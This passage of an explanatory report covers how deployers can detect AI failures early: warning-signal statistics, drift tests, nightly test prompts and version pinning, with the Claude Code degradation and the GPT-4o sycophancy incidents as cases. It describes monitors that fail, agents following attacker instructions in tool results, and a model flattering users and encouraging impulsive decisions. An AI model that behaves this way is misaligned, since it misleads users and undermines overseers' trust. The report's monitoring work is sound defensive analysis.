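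The refund agent's deployer can run the same check. If refunds in foreign currencies fail more often, a monitor that recognises foreign currencies will have a good AUROC. The deployer should compare failed foreign-currency refunds with successful ones and see whether their scores differ before the failures begin.

### Alarms that follow people's suspicions

An alarm may also come before an event is officially recorded but after the people on the spot have noticed it. A well-studied example is the alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that many hospitals use from Epic, a maker of medical-records software. In a 2024 evaluation by Kamran and colleagues, cited by De Negri and colleagues, the alert's AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions. It fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 for predictions made before clinicians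 had ordered a relevant test or treatment. The alert seems to have been partly reacting to the clinicians' suspicions.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found the same weakness in live use. Across 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023, the alert's median lead time was zero minutes. Within a six-hour window, it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. An updated version did better in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Among the cases it caught, its median lead over clinicians' first action on suspected sepsis ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across four hospital systems.

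*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues that a model that uses records of tests and consultations can predict the outcome well without adding anything to what the clinicians already know. An AI monitor can have the same problem if its inputs include staff notes, escalations or reopened cases. To rule this out, the deployer has to log when a person first questioned each case and count only earlier alarms as early warnings.

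### The missing healthy cases

After an incident, investigators usually collect the failed runs and look for what they have in common. Suppose the retailer does this with 40 failed refund runs and finds that 36 of them contained a repeated tool call. A sign that appears in 90% of failures looks like an excellent warning. The retailer then checks the 960 healthy runs from the same period. (The counts are invented.)

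| | Repeated tool call | No repeated call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Healthy runs | 864 | 96 | 960 |
| All runs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The agent repeats a call in 90% of failed runs, but also in 90% of healthy ones. Of the 900 runs with a repeated call, 36 failed, or 4%. Of the 100 runs without one, 4 failed, which is also 4%. A repeated call therefore doesn't help predict failure. If only 48 healthy runs had contained a repeated call, 36 of the 84 runs with one would have failed, or 43%, and it would have been a good warning sign. The failed runs would be the same in both cases, so examining them alone can't show whether the sign is useful.

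Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, connect this mistake to a 1968 court case. A California prosecutor argued that the chance of a random person matching a witness's description was less than 1 in 12 million. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction, because a low chance that an innocent person matches is not the same as a low chance that a person who matches is innocent. In a large city, several people might fit. With failures the confusion is between the chance of the sign given a failure, P(S|F), and the chance of a failure given the sign, P(F|S). Bayes' theorem connects them:

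P(F|S) = P(S|F) × P(F) / P(S)

For the refund table, this gives 0.90 × 0.04 / 0.90 = 0.04. A review of failures supplies only the first of the three numbers used in this calculation.

Ecologists have looked for statistical signs that a lake or a fish stock is about to collapse. Two popular signs are rising variance and rising autocorrelation, meaning that each measurement increasingly resembles the one before. Theory predicts both when some slow pressure is pushing the system towards a tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population under no such pressure and examined only the 266 simulations in which it died out by chance. Many of these showed a marked rise in both signs before the collapse, a far larger share than among simulations in general.

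Boettiger and Hastings do not count these as successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse. At the time of each supposed forecast, the population was still likely to recover, and the apparent trend was only the start of the unlucky streak that the researchers had selected for. A security team that reviews only its breaches can make the same error with a noisy measure, because any measure that happened to be rising before a breach will look like a precursor. To avoid this error, Boettiger and Hastings recommend replication, in which researchers observe a full set of comparable systems, including the ones that survive.

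In the financial data studied in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, variability rose strongly before every known market crash, but also on seven occasions with no crash afterwards. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify whole classes of systems that always show the classic warning signs but never reach a tipping point. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, describe simple ecological models that collapse without showing these signs.

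Including the healthy cases also shows how many false alarms come with a long lead time. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* describes an experiment with replicated populations in which a loose threshold gave warning up to 16 days ahead, but its false-positive rate was above 50%. A stricter threshold cut that rate to about 10% and still caught up to 65% of the collapses.

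A deployer can use a random sample of healthy runs instead of reviewing them all, and have someone look for the sign without knowing which runs failed. This gives the recall and the false-alarm rate, which the deployer can combine with its overall failure rate to calculate the precision.

### A ladder of evidence

The table lists five levels of evidence that a signal warns of failure, from weakest to strongest, and applies them to one of the retailer's candidate signals. That signal is refund requests with no order number, which may warn that the agent will email one customer's data to another.

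| Evidence | What the retailer would have | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Engineers reason that without an order number the agent will search by name and may pick the wrong person | The reasoning may be mistaken |
| Signs found in hindsight | All three misdirected emails so far began with such a request | Most harmless requests may lack a number too |
| Association, with healthy cases included | The number is missing far more often in failed cases than in a sample of healthy ones | The pattern may be particular to past data, or come too late |
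| Prediction on unseen data at a fixed threshold | An alarm set on spring data catches a known share of summer's failures before the email leaves | Acting on the alarm may not help |
| A trial of acting on the alarm | Clerks handle a random half of the flagged cases, and that half has fewer misdirected emails | The benefit may fade when the agent or its users change |

Most published lists of warning signs for AI systems are based on expert opinion, including the views of participants in NIST's workshops. The overfilled tower at Texas City was identified as a warning sign in hindsight, though there were strong engineering reasons to take it seriously. The market-crash study includes the periods without a crash, so its evidence shows an association between the warning sign and crashes. De Negri and colleagues' probes predicted one kind of failure, on two of three models and within one range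 of false-alarm rates.

Many monitors whose scores correlate well with failure still fail to predict it. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor meant to predict whether an agent that had just received a tool result containing an attacker's instructions would follow them. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to obey. Two related monitors, with thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms, gave 19% and 20% on new cases. The first monitor is hardly ready for use, although Gao had wanted at least 40 positive cases and considers the test too small to settle the matter.

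There can also be too few healthy cases to verify a threshold's false alarm rate. Gao calculates that a deployer needs at least 59 independent healthy cases before it can say with 95% confidence that any threshold keeps false alarms to 5%. If each healthy case has a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance that 58 independent cases all stay below it is 0.95 to the power of 58, or 5.1%. With 59 cases it drops to 4.8%, which is below the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

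Accurately predicting failure doesn't guarantee that acting on the prediction will help, and trials that test this are the rarest kind of evidence. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its instructions. On a set of research questions, even the gentlest version of the intervention cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5%, while another agent's hardly changed. The only clear improvement was from 5.8% to 8.6%, in a household simulation where the agent almost always failed without intervention.

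Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with a short formula. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of good runs that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and intervening helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on the household tasks, p was about 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. The break-even failure rate was 82%, so the formula predicted a small gain. An agent that fails in 4% of runs is in a very different position, because the intervention would have to rescue failing runs at more than 24 times the rate at which it ruins good ones. Handing a flagged refund to a clerk should ruin far fewer runs than interrupting the agent, but the retailer would have to measure that. Vasudev and colleagues measured task success on benchmarks, so their work doesn't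 show whether such alarms reduce incidents in a live system.

How much evidence a CISO needs depends on what the alarm will do. Expert opinion is enough to justify removing permissions the agent doesn't use, since that is worth doing even if no failure is coming. An alarm that stops refunds automatically can cause failures of its own, so it should first pass a trial on a small random share of cases. If misdirected emails are too rare for such a trial to show a difference, the retailer can instead count how often the agent opens the wrong customer's record.

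## Does drift in data or outputs foretell failure?

Banks watch for drift because they learn late whether their predictions were right. A bank that lends to 100 people with a predicted default rate of 5% must wait a year to see whether about five of them default, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Until then, it can check whether its new borrowers resemble the people whose records it used to build its model. If they don't, the bank has reason to doubt the predictions.

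The same reasoning applies to any AI system whose errors take time to surface. But drift is a useful warning only if it tends to lead to errors, and the evidence for that is mixed.

### Three kinds of drift

Suppose that 60% of the refund agent's requests concern damaged goods, 30% late deliveries and 10% changes of mind, and that the agent decides 95% of each type correctly. (The agent's figures here and below are invented.)

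After Christmas, the mix shifts to 45%, 35% and 20%, which is input drift. The agent is equally good at all three types, so its accuracy stays at 95%. Input drift lowers accuracy only if it brings more of the cases that the system handles badly. If the agent got 97% of the damaged goods and late deliveries right but only 80% of the changes of mind, the same shift would lower its accuracy from 95.3% to 93.6%.

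The agent rejects most change-of-mind claims, as the refund policy requires, so its rejection rate rises too. This output drift is harmless here because the rejections are correct. But a fault that made the agent reject valid claims would also raise the rate, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the agent has a fault.

In February, the retailer cuts its refund window from 60 days to 30, but nobody updates the policy document that the agent reads. The agent therefore keeps approving the 12% of requests that concern purchases 31 to 60 days old. These approvals used to be correct but are now wrong, so accuracy falls from 95% to 83%. This is concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. A monitor that watches only the requests and the agent's decisions will detect no drift, because neither has changed.

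Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) call input drift "covariate shift" in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a position paper on predictive models in medicine. They also define "label shift", a change in how common each correct answer is, as when flu becomes more common in winter. Label shift differs from output drift because a system's outputs may be wrong.

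### The population stability index

The most common measure of drift in banking is the population stability index. For each category, let e be its share in the baseline and a its share now. The index is the sum of (a − e) ln(a/e) over all the categories, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the refund requests after Christmas:

| Request type | Baseline (e) | Now (a) | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
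| Damaged goods | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.043 |
| Late delivery | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.008 |
| Change of mind | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.069 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.120 |

No term can be negative, so a rise in one category never cancels a fall in another. The smallest category contributes more than half of the total because its share doubled.

By convention, an index below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything above 0.25 calls for action. The retailer's 0.12 would count as moderate. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) traces these cut-offs to a 1994 work by Lewis, who described the index without stating a statistical hypothesis for it to test. Yurdakul's *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018) notes that people use the cut-offs without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

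Both error rates depend heavily on the number of cases, but the cut-offs don't change with it. Even if the retailer's mix of requests had not changed, the index would be 0.12 or more in about 7% of batches of 50 requests, but almost never in batches of 500.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect by simulating 30 days of monitoring with no drift. Singh drew each day's batch at random from the same public dataset of about 30,000 people, with 14 features such as age, and set the cut-off at 0.2. The index gave false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300. Singh split features into ten categories, which makes the index noisier than splitting them into three would.

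### Comparing batches of text

A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between an old batch and a new one. One way is to pool the two batches, split the pool at random into two new groups, and measure the difference between them. The tester repeats this 999 times to get a range of differences that chance can produce. If fewer than 5% of them match or exceed the difference between the original batches, the test raises an alarm.

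For a number such as the refund amount, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of cases below each amount in the two batches and uses the largest gap. If 70% of old refunds and 55% of new ones were under $50, the gap at $50 would be 15 percentage points.

For text, an embedding model first turns each message into a long list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The simplest measure of drift is the distance between the average embedding of the old messages and that of the new ones. Maximum mean discrepancy can also detect differences in how the messages spread around the average. Another approach trains a classifier to tell old messages from new ones. If its AUROC on messages it hasn't seen is well above 0.5, the batches differ.

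These methods don't all detect the same changes. When Singh gradually shifted people's ages in the data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift, while maximum mean discrepancy at its default settings detected almost nothing. A measure that covers all the fields at once can miss a change in one field. However, Singh's false-alarm counts for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test look too low, because they are below one per 30 days and even a single daily test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 in that time.

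Very large batches create the opposite problem. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that a significance test on a large sample can flag differences too small to matter. A retailer that compares 100,000 emails with another 100,000 will nearly always find some statistically significant drift.

### Estimating accuracy when answers come late

Having people check a random sample of decisions is the most direct way to find out whether drift has done harm. If clerks re-examine 200 refund decisions and find 95% of them correct, the true rate is probably within about three percentage points of that. This assumes that the sample is random and that the clerks apply the current policy. Checking only the cases customers complained about would make the agent look much worse than it is.

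Accuracy can be estimated without clerks if the model attaches a probability to each answer, as many do. The average of those probabilities is the estimate. It is good only if the model is calibrated and stays calibrated after the drift. A calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 90%. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that such assumptions are difficult to validate. They fail in the refund-window case, where the agent is as confident as before, so the estimate stays at 95% while the true accuracy is 83%.

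A language-model judge can grade every decision, but it must have the right answer. Confident language easily swayed Advani's judges, and a judge given the old refund policy would approve the agent's mistakes. The judge must also stay the same over time, but its supplier may change it without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a set of "anchor" cases with permanent human labels, which the current judge re-scores at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores move away from the human labels, the judge has drifted. The comparison needs a test designed for repeated use, since a standard test rerun after every new observation raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

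Zhang and colleagues combine a few human labels with many from a model. Suppose a model acting as judge finds errors in 4% of 3,300 refund decisions. Clerks check another 200 and find errors in 6% of them, while the judge finds errors in 2% of the same 200. The judge underestimates the error rate in that sample by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4% + (6% − 2%) = 8%. If the judge flagged only real errors, the margin of error is about 2.8 points, compared with 3.3 for the clerks' sample alone. The method doesn't require an accurate judge, but with a poor one the estimate is little more precise than the clerks' sample alone.

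In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. The monitor received one human label and 15 model-generated labels at each step. The model's average error crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500 using both kinds of label, and at about step 530 using human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, the alarm came at about step 450. All three alarms were late, partly because the method averages errors over the whole period since launch, so old successes dilute recent failures.

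### Do drift alarms track lost performance?

Earlier research had shown that drift in data does not always lower a model's performance. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found that two-sample tests detected shifts best when a pre-trained classifier condensed the data first. They also looked for ways to judge whether a shift was harmful. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* then tracked 128 pairs of models and datasets and found that performance degraded over time in 91% of them. Data drift could not explain all of this degradation, as some models performed well on data that drifted.

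*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) treats the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after it. A drift test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's AUROC hardly moved, so the drift test gave a false alarm if read as a prediction of lost accuracy. Kore and colleagues still consider such alarms useful, because a hospital that can't afford constant labelling can use them to decide when to pay for a fresh evaluation.

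The tests also needed a lot of data. When the researchers artificially raised the share of male patients, batches of 500 images never produced a significant result. With batches of 4,000, the result became significant once the increase reached 40%. A small clinic could need months to collect that many X-rays.

More recent studies have tried to separate harmful drift from harmless drift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that shifting a column of random noise changes the data but shouldn't reduce accuracy. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) built a more demanding version of this check in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* They altered two chest X-ray classifiers' internal representations of each image only in directions that the final layer ignores, and every output stayed the same to at least 13 decimal places.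 They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them.

| Test | Alarms from internal representations | Alarms from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Images altered in 30 ways | 97% | 52% |
| Internal changes with no effect on outputs | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Unaltered images | 3% to 7% | 3% to 7% |

Some of the altered images did make the classifiers perform worse. Badea and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The average shift in output probabilities predicted the rise in this score with a typical error of 0.007, against 0.015 for guessing the average rise. Signals from the internal representations did no better than that guess. When they measured harm as a loss of AUROC instead, one of the internal signals predicted it best, so no single signal was best for both measures.

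Neither classifier met the quality standard that the researchers had set in advance, and the image changes were artificial. Still, the result for changes with no effect on outputs was similar on two other models. It suggests caution with embedding-based alarms on text, which also respond to any change in the messages, whether or not it affects the agent's decisions.

In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor designed to ignore harmless drift. They train a model whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of each prediction, then record how often these versions disagree with the main prediction on familiar data. In use, the monitor raises an alarm if disagreement exceeds nearly all of the recorded values.

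The researchers tested the monitor on a model that uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. The model was trained on data from before 2018 and performed almost as well in later years. The monitor raised few alarms, unlike some of the methods they compared it with. In another test, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gave it growing shares of patients from other age groups. The model's performance fell clearly, and the monitor and the other methods all raised alarms. On three public datasets with harmful drift, the monitor detected 38% to 89% of cases from ten unlabelled examples and 69% to 99% from 50, though results on one dataset varied widely between runs.

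A retailer that rents a closed model can't add such a layer. Even with an open model, the monitor uses only the inputs and the model's predictions, so it would miss the shorter refund window.

Evidence from live systems is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in live production. Most of the evidence on generative AI came from outside academic journals and from vendors' claims.

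### Steady answers, falling accuracy

A language model can also fail while its answers look steady. Şenol (2026) tested this in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, using 100-turn conversations in which a model had to track, for example, a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Each turn had one exact right answer. Three models each went through 30 conversations with the full history in view.

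Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It fell even in conversations where the questions never became harder. When Şenol replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy in those easy conversations stayed at 82% to 86%.

Şenol also tracked signs that a deployer could measure without knowing the right answers. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

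| Measure (0 to 1) | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Similarity of repeated replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence between reasoning steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The replies became more alike as the model failed. Agreement between repeated answers fell, but slowly and mostly after the model had lost its accuracy. A model with the wrong stock figure in its history can reason from it consistently at every turn.

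In a further analysis, Şenol made the questions harder partway through the conversations with correct summaries. An alarm on coherence detected 5, 5 and 8 of 18 such changes on the three models. Coherence and accuracy both triggered an alarm in 14 conversations, and coherence did so first in only four of them.

None of the three models is close to today's best, and a stronger open model was left out because the tasks were too easy for it. The speed of the collapse is therefore a poor guide to how fast a current agent would fail. The mismatch between the measures matters more, because any model can produce fluent, consistent text that is wrong.

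One conversation also contains too few answers to reveal a moderate decline, even if someone marks every one. Suppose accuracy falls from p₀ to p₁, and let σ = √(p(1 − p)) for each. With false alarms held to 5%, a monitor that averages n independent answers has an 80% chance of noticing the fall only if

p₀ − p₁ ≥ (1.64 σ₀ + 0.84 σ₁) / √n

If accuracy starts at 80%, a deployer who marks 20 answers from one conversation can detect only a fall of about 24 points or more. Pooling six conversations lets them detect a fall of 10 points, and pooling 18 lets them detect a fall of 5. A deployer will therefore learn more from marking a few answers in each of many conversations than from watching one closely, although they can't tell from a pooled figure which conversation is going wrong.

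### Acting on a drift alarm

Drift alarms take few resources to run and can go off before any failure, as an alarm on the jump in "pending" refunds would have. But most of the evidence above suggests that an alarm is a reason to check a sample of decisions, not proof that the system needs fixing.

Dolin and colleagues recommend a similar sequence for medical models. A hospital first tests whether the data has changed. If it has, the hospital tests whether performance has fallen by more than it has chosen to tolerate, and then looks for the patient groups most affected, since an average can hide a serious decline in one group. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that scarce labels remain an open problem at every stage.

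If the first step looks only at inputs and outputs, the shorter refund window would never trigger an alarm, and nobody would check the decisions. The retailer therefore also needs clerks to check a small random sample of decisions every week, whether or not an alarm has sounded. With accuracy down from 95% to 83%, a sample of 50 would contain eight or nine errors on average instead of two or three.

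Even that check comes after the first wrong refunds. The retailer can get an earlier warning of this kind of change without statistics, because it sets its own refund policy. If whoever changes the policy must first notify the agent's owner, the owner can update the document before the new refund window takes effect.

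## Can a supplier's unannounced change be caught before it does harm?

A retailer can make its own staff report a policy change before it takes effect, but it has less control over its suppliers, who can also change how the refund agent behaves. If the retailer can stay on the old version for a while, it can test the new one and catch a bad change before it affects customers. If the supplier changes the system for everyone at once, the retailer can only detect the change afterwards, ideally before it causes serious harm.

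### What can change under the same name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes changes at several layers of a deployed system. A supplier may alter the model itself, for example by training it further or by storing its weights less precisely to save money. It may instead change what surrounds the model, such as its hidden instructions, its safety filters, or the rules that send each request to a particular server.

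When a supplier changes a model, the name often stays the same. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times. A name like this is an alias, which points to whichever version the supplier currently recommends. A snapshot is one fixed version, usually with a date in its name.

A deployer that buys a finished agent also depends on the supplier's harness, including its default settings and how it handles memory. Some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it passed subtasks to a smaller model more often than they expected. This was visible only in the detailed logs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

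### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating reports that Claude Code had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Live | Effect | What internal tests showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium, to shorten waits | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent | Slightly worse results, much faster |
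| Old reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it was doing things | Nothing wrong |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 April to 20 April | Worse code | No decline at first, then a 3% drop on a broader set of tests |

All three faults were in the product around the model. The model's weights did not change, and neither did the interface that other companies' software uses to call it. Anthropic removed the last of the faults in a release on 20 April.

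The tests failed for different reasons. Anthropic knew that medium effort reduced quality somewhat but misjudged how much users would mind. It explained that change in a dialog inside the product, so people using it directly were notified, but a company running the agent unattended might not have been.

The memory bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which were rare in testing but common in at least one user's work. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, counted 11 such sessions open on his machine and estimated that he spent more time in them than in fresh ones.

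The short-reply instruction passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran more tests on each version. Because the three changes reached different users on different dates, their combined effect looked like random variation.

### What the users' logs showed

Some users had measured the decline themselves. The fullest analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. Stella Laurenzo filed a complaint with the same figures on Anthropic's GitHub page on 2 April, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*.

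The main measure was the number of files the agent read per edit. An agent that reads less before it edits is more likely to break code it hasn't seen. The ratio fell from 6.6 before 13 February to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files the agent had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

| Week starting | Reads per edit | Known change that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
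| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Model begins to set its own reasoning length (9 February) |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort becomes the default (4 March) |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Memory bug (26 March) |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Most of the fall came before 4 March, so the first confirmed change can't have caused that part. The analysis attributes the fall to shallower reasoning, which it links to a February setting that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that this setting affects only what users see. He named two other changes that would have affected reasoning depth: the new effort default, which he dated to 3 March, and the launch of Opus 4.6 on 9 February, after which the model set its own reasoning length.

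The second of these fits the timing better. After reading five transcripts from another user, Cherny wrote that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, even though effort was set to high. This makes the February change a plausible cause of the early decline, but Anthropic's postmortem does not list it among the three confirmed faults.

The users' work may also have changed. Based on the counts and percentages in the analysis, the good period contains only about 1,200 edits (80 a day), while the next three weeks contain about 14,000 (620 a day). Either logs are missing from the good period (the user reports losing many from January), or the agent was doing much more editing from mid-February, and possibly a different kind of editing. For instance, writing new files requires less reading than fixing old ones.

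Another of the analysis's measures is weaker than it looks because the users chose what to count in hindsight. They wrote a filter that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" when the agent tried to stop early, and they added each phrase in response to a particular incident. The filter fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before.

### When an alarm could have sounded

If users had monitored the ratio live, with an alarm set at half the 6.6 baseline, the alarm would have gone off at the end of the week of 16 February, when the ratio was 2.8. That is ten days before the first confirmed change and two weeks before 8 March, when, according to the analysis, users reported the decline. Users would have known that the agent was behaving differently in time to review its recent edits before merging more.

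It would not have been a warning of the March and April changes, which Anthropic made for reasons unrelated to how often the agent read files in February. The ratio would not have revealed those changes as they happened either. If the users had reset the baseline to 3.0, the average for the last two weeks of February, the alarm threshold would have been 1.5. The ratio never fell that low before the data ended on 1 April, two weeks before the short-reply instruction.

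The threshold was also chosen afterwards. The first three weekly values were 21.8, 6.3 and 5.2, so the ratio was already falling during the "good" period, and three weeks of data were too few to establish how much it normally varied. The case gives a good reason to record such a ratio, and it shows an association between the ratio and users' complaints in one group's work, but it doesn't show how often the ratio falls when nothing is wrong.

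### Two earlier cases

Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. According to its report *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a fault introduced on 5 August 2025 sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic caused the first fault to affect many more requests, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour on 31 August.

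Users noticed the problem first, in early August. Their reports looked like ordinary complaints until late that month, when Anthropic began investigating. Anthropic's benchmarks looked normal throughout, partly because the model often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic released a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

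OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's standard tests, which did not measure sycophancy, showed good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update on 24 April 2025 without announcing it in advance.

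OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after what VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) calls widespread reports of excessive flattery. The user ratings had been misleading, because people tend to give a thumbs-up to a model that agrees with them. OpenAI had also begun to train the model on those ratings, which probably strengthened the flattery. A deployer that judges its agent by customer satisfaction could miss the same fault in, for example, a refund agent that pleases customers by approving every claim.

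In all three cases, people noticed the fault before the standard tests detected it. These cases may overstate how good people are at spotting faults, since suppliers rarely publish accounts of faults that their tests caught.

### Pinning versions

The simplest defence is to pin the model version, so that nothing changes until the deployer chooses. Abraham and Bucknall checked nine suppliers that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented a snapshot that customers can pin, and only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias points to. No supplier published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety tests. One author scored the suppliers from public documents, and a co-author then audited the evidence.

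Pinning the model would not have helped with Claude Code, because the model never changed. A deployer also has to pin the harness, if the supplier allows it. The deployer can then check whether an update caused a problem by going back to the previous version. *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes such a test. A user's coding tool had begun to cut off long answers. The problem disappeared when the user downgraded, returned with the update, and disappeared again after a second downgrade. The model and the prompts were the same each time, so the update was almost certainly the cause.

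Deployers should also specify every setting they rely on instead of accepting the default. Someone who had set Claude Code's reasoning effort to high would not have depended on the default that Anthropic changed on 4 March. None of this protects against faults on the supplier's servers, such as those of August 2025.

### A fixed set of test prompts

To catch changes that pinning can't prevent, the retailer can replay the same 50 past refund requests every night in a test copy of its system and compare the decisions with the known right answers. Because the requests are the same each night, changes in the mix of customer requests can't distort the results, as they can with most drift statistics.

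How quickly it works depends on the size of the fall. Suppose the agent normally gets 95% right. By the formula for noticing a fall in accuracy, with 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of success, a drop to 83% takes about 32 answers, so one night is usually enough. A drop to 92% takes about 380 answers, or eight nights. On harder tasks the noise is greater. If a coding agent normally passes 60% of its tests, a three-point drop takes about 1,650 answers, or 33 nights at 50 a night. The short-reply instruction was live for four days. (These figures treat every answer as an independent draw. Tasks that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails add less noise, so a well-chosen set can do better.)

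Public trackers face the same limits. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots each day's pass rate on coding tasks with a 90% confidence interval, which is the right way to keep people from reading too much into one bad day.

Rare faults are even harder to catch. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and each test prompt independently has the same chance, a nightly run of 50 prompts has only a 33% chance of including even one that is affected. The answer to an affected prompt may also still be correct. If 16% of requests went to the wrong server, about eight of the 50 prompts would be affected.

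The tests also have to resemble real use. A nightly test that opens a fresh session each time would never have triggered Claude Code's memory bug, so at least a few tests should resume a session after a long pause. The tests should go through the same harness and cloud provider as the live agent. In August 2025, misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service but at 0.18% on Amazon's. The retailer should read its contract before testing, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine suppliers have terms that restrict benchmarking or might discourage outside testing.

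### Is it still the same model?

A different kind of test checks whether the model's outputs still come from the same distribution, regardless of their quality. This can be far cheaper, because even a tiny change to a model's weights slightly shifts the probability of every possible next token.

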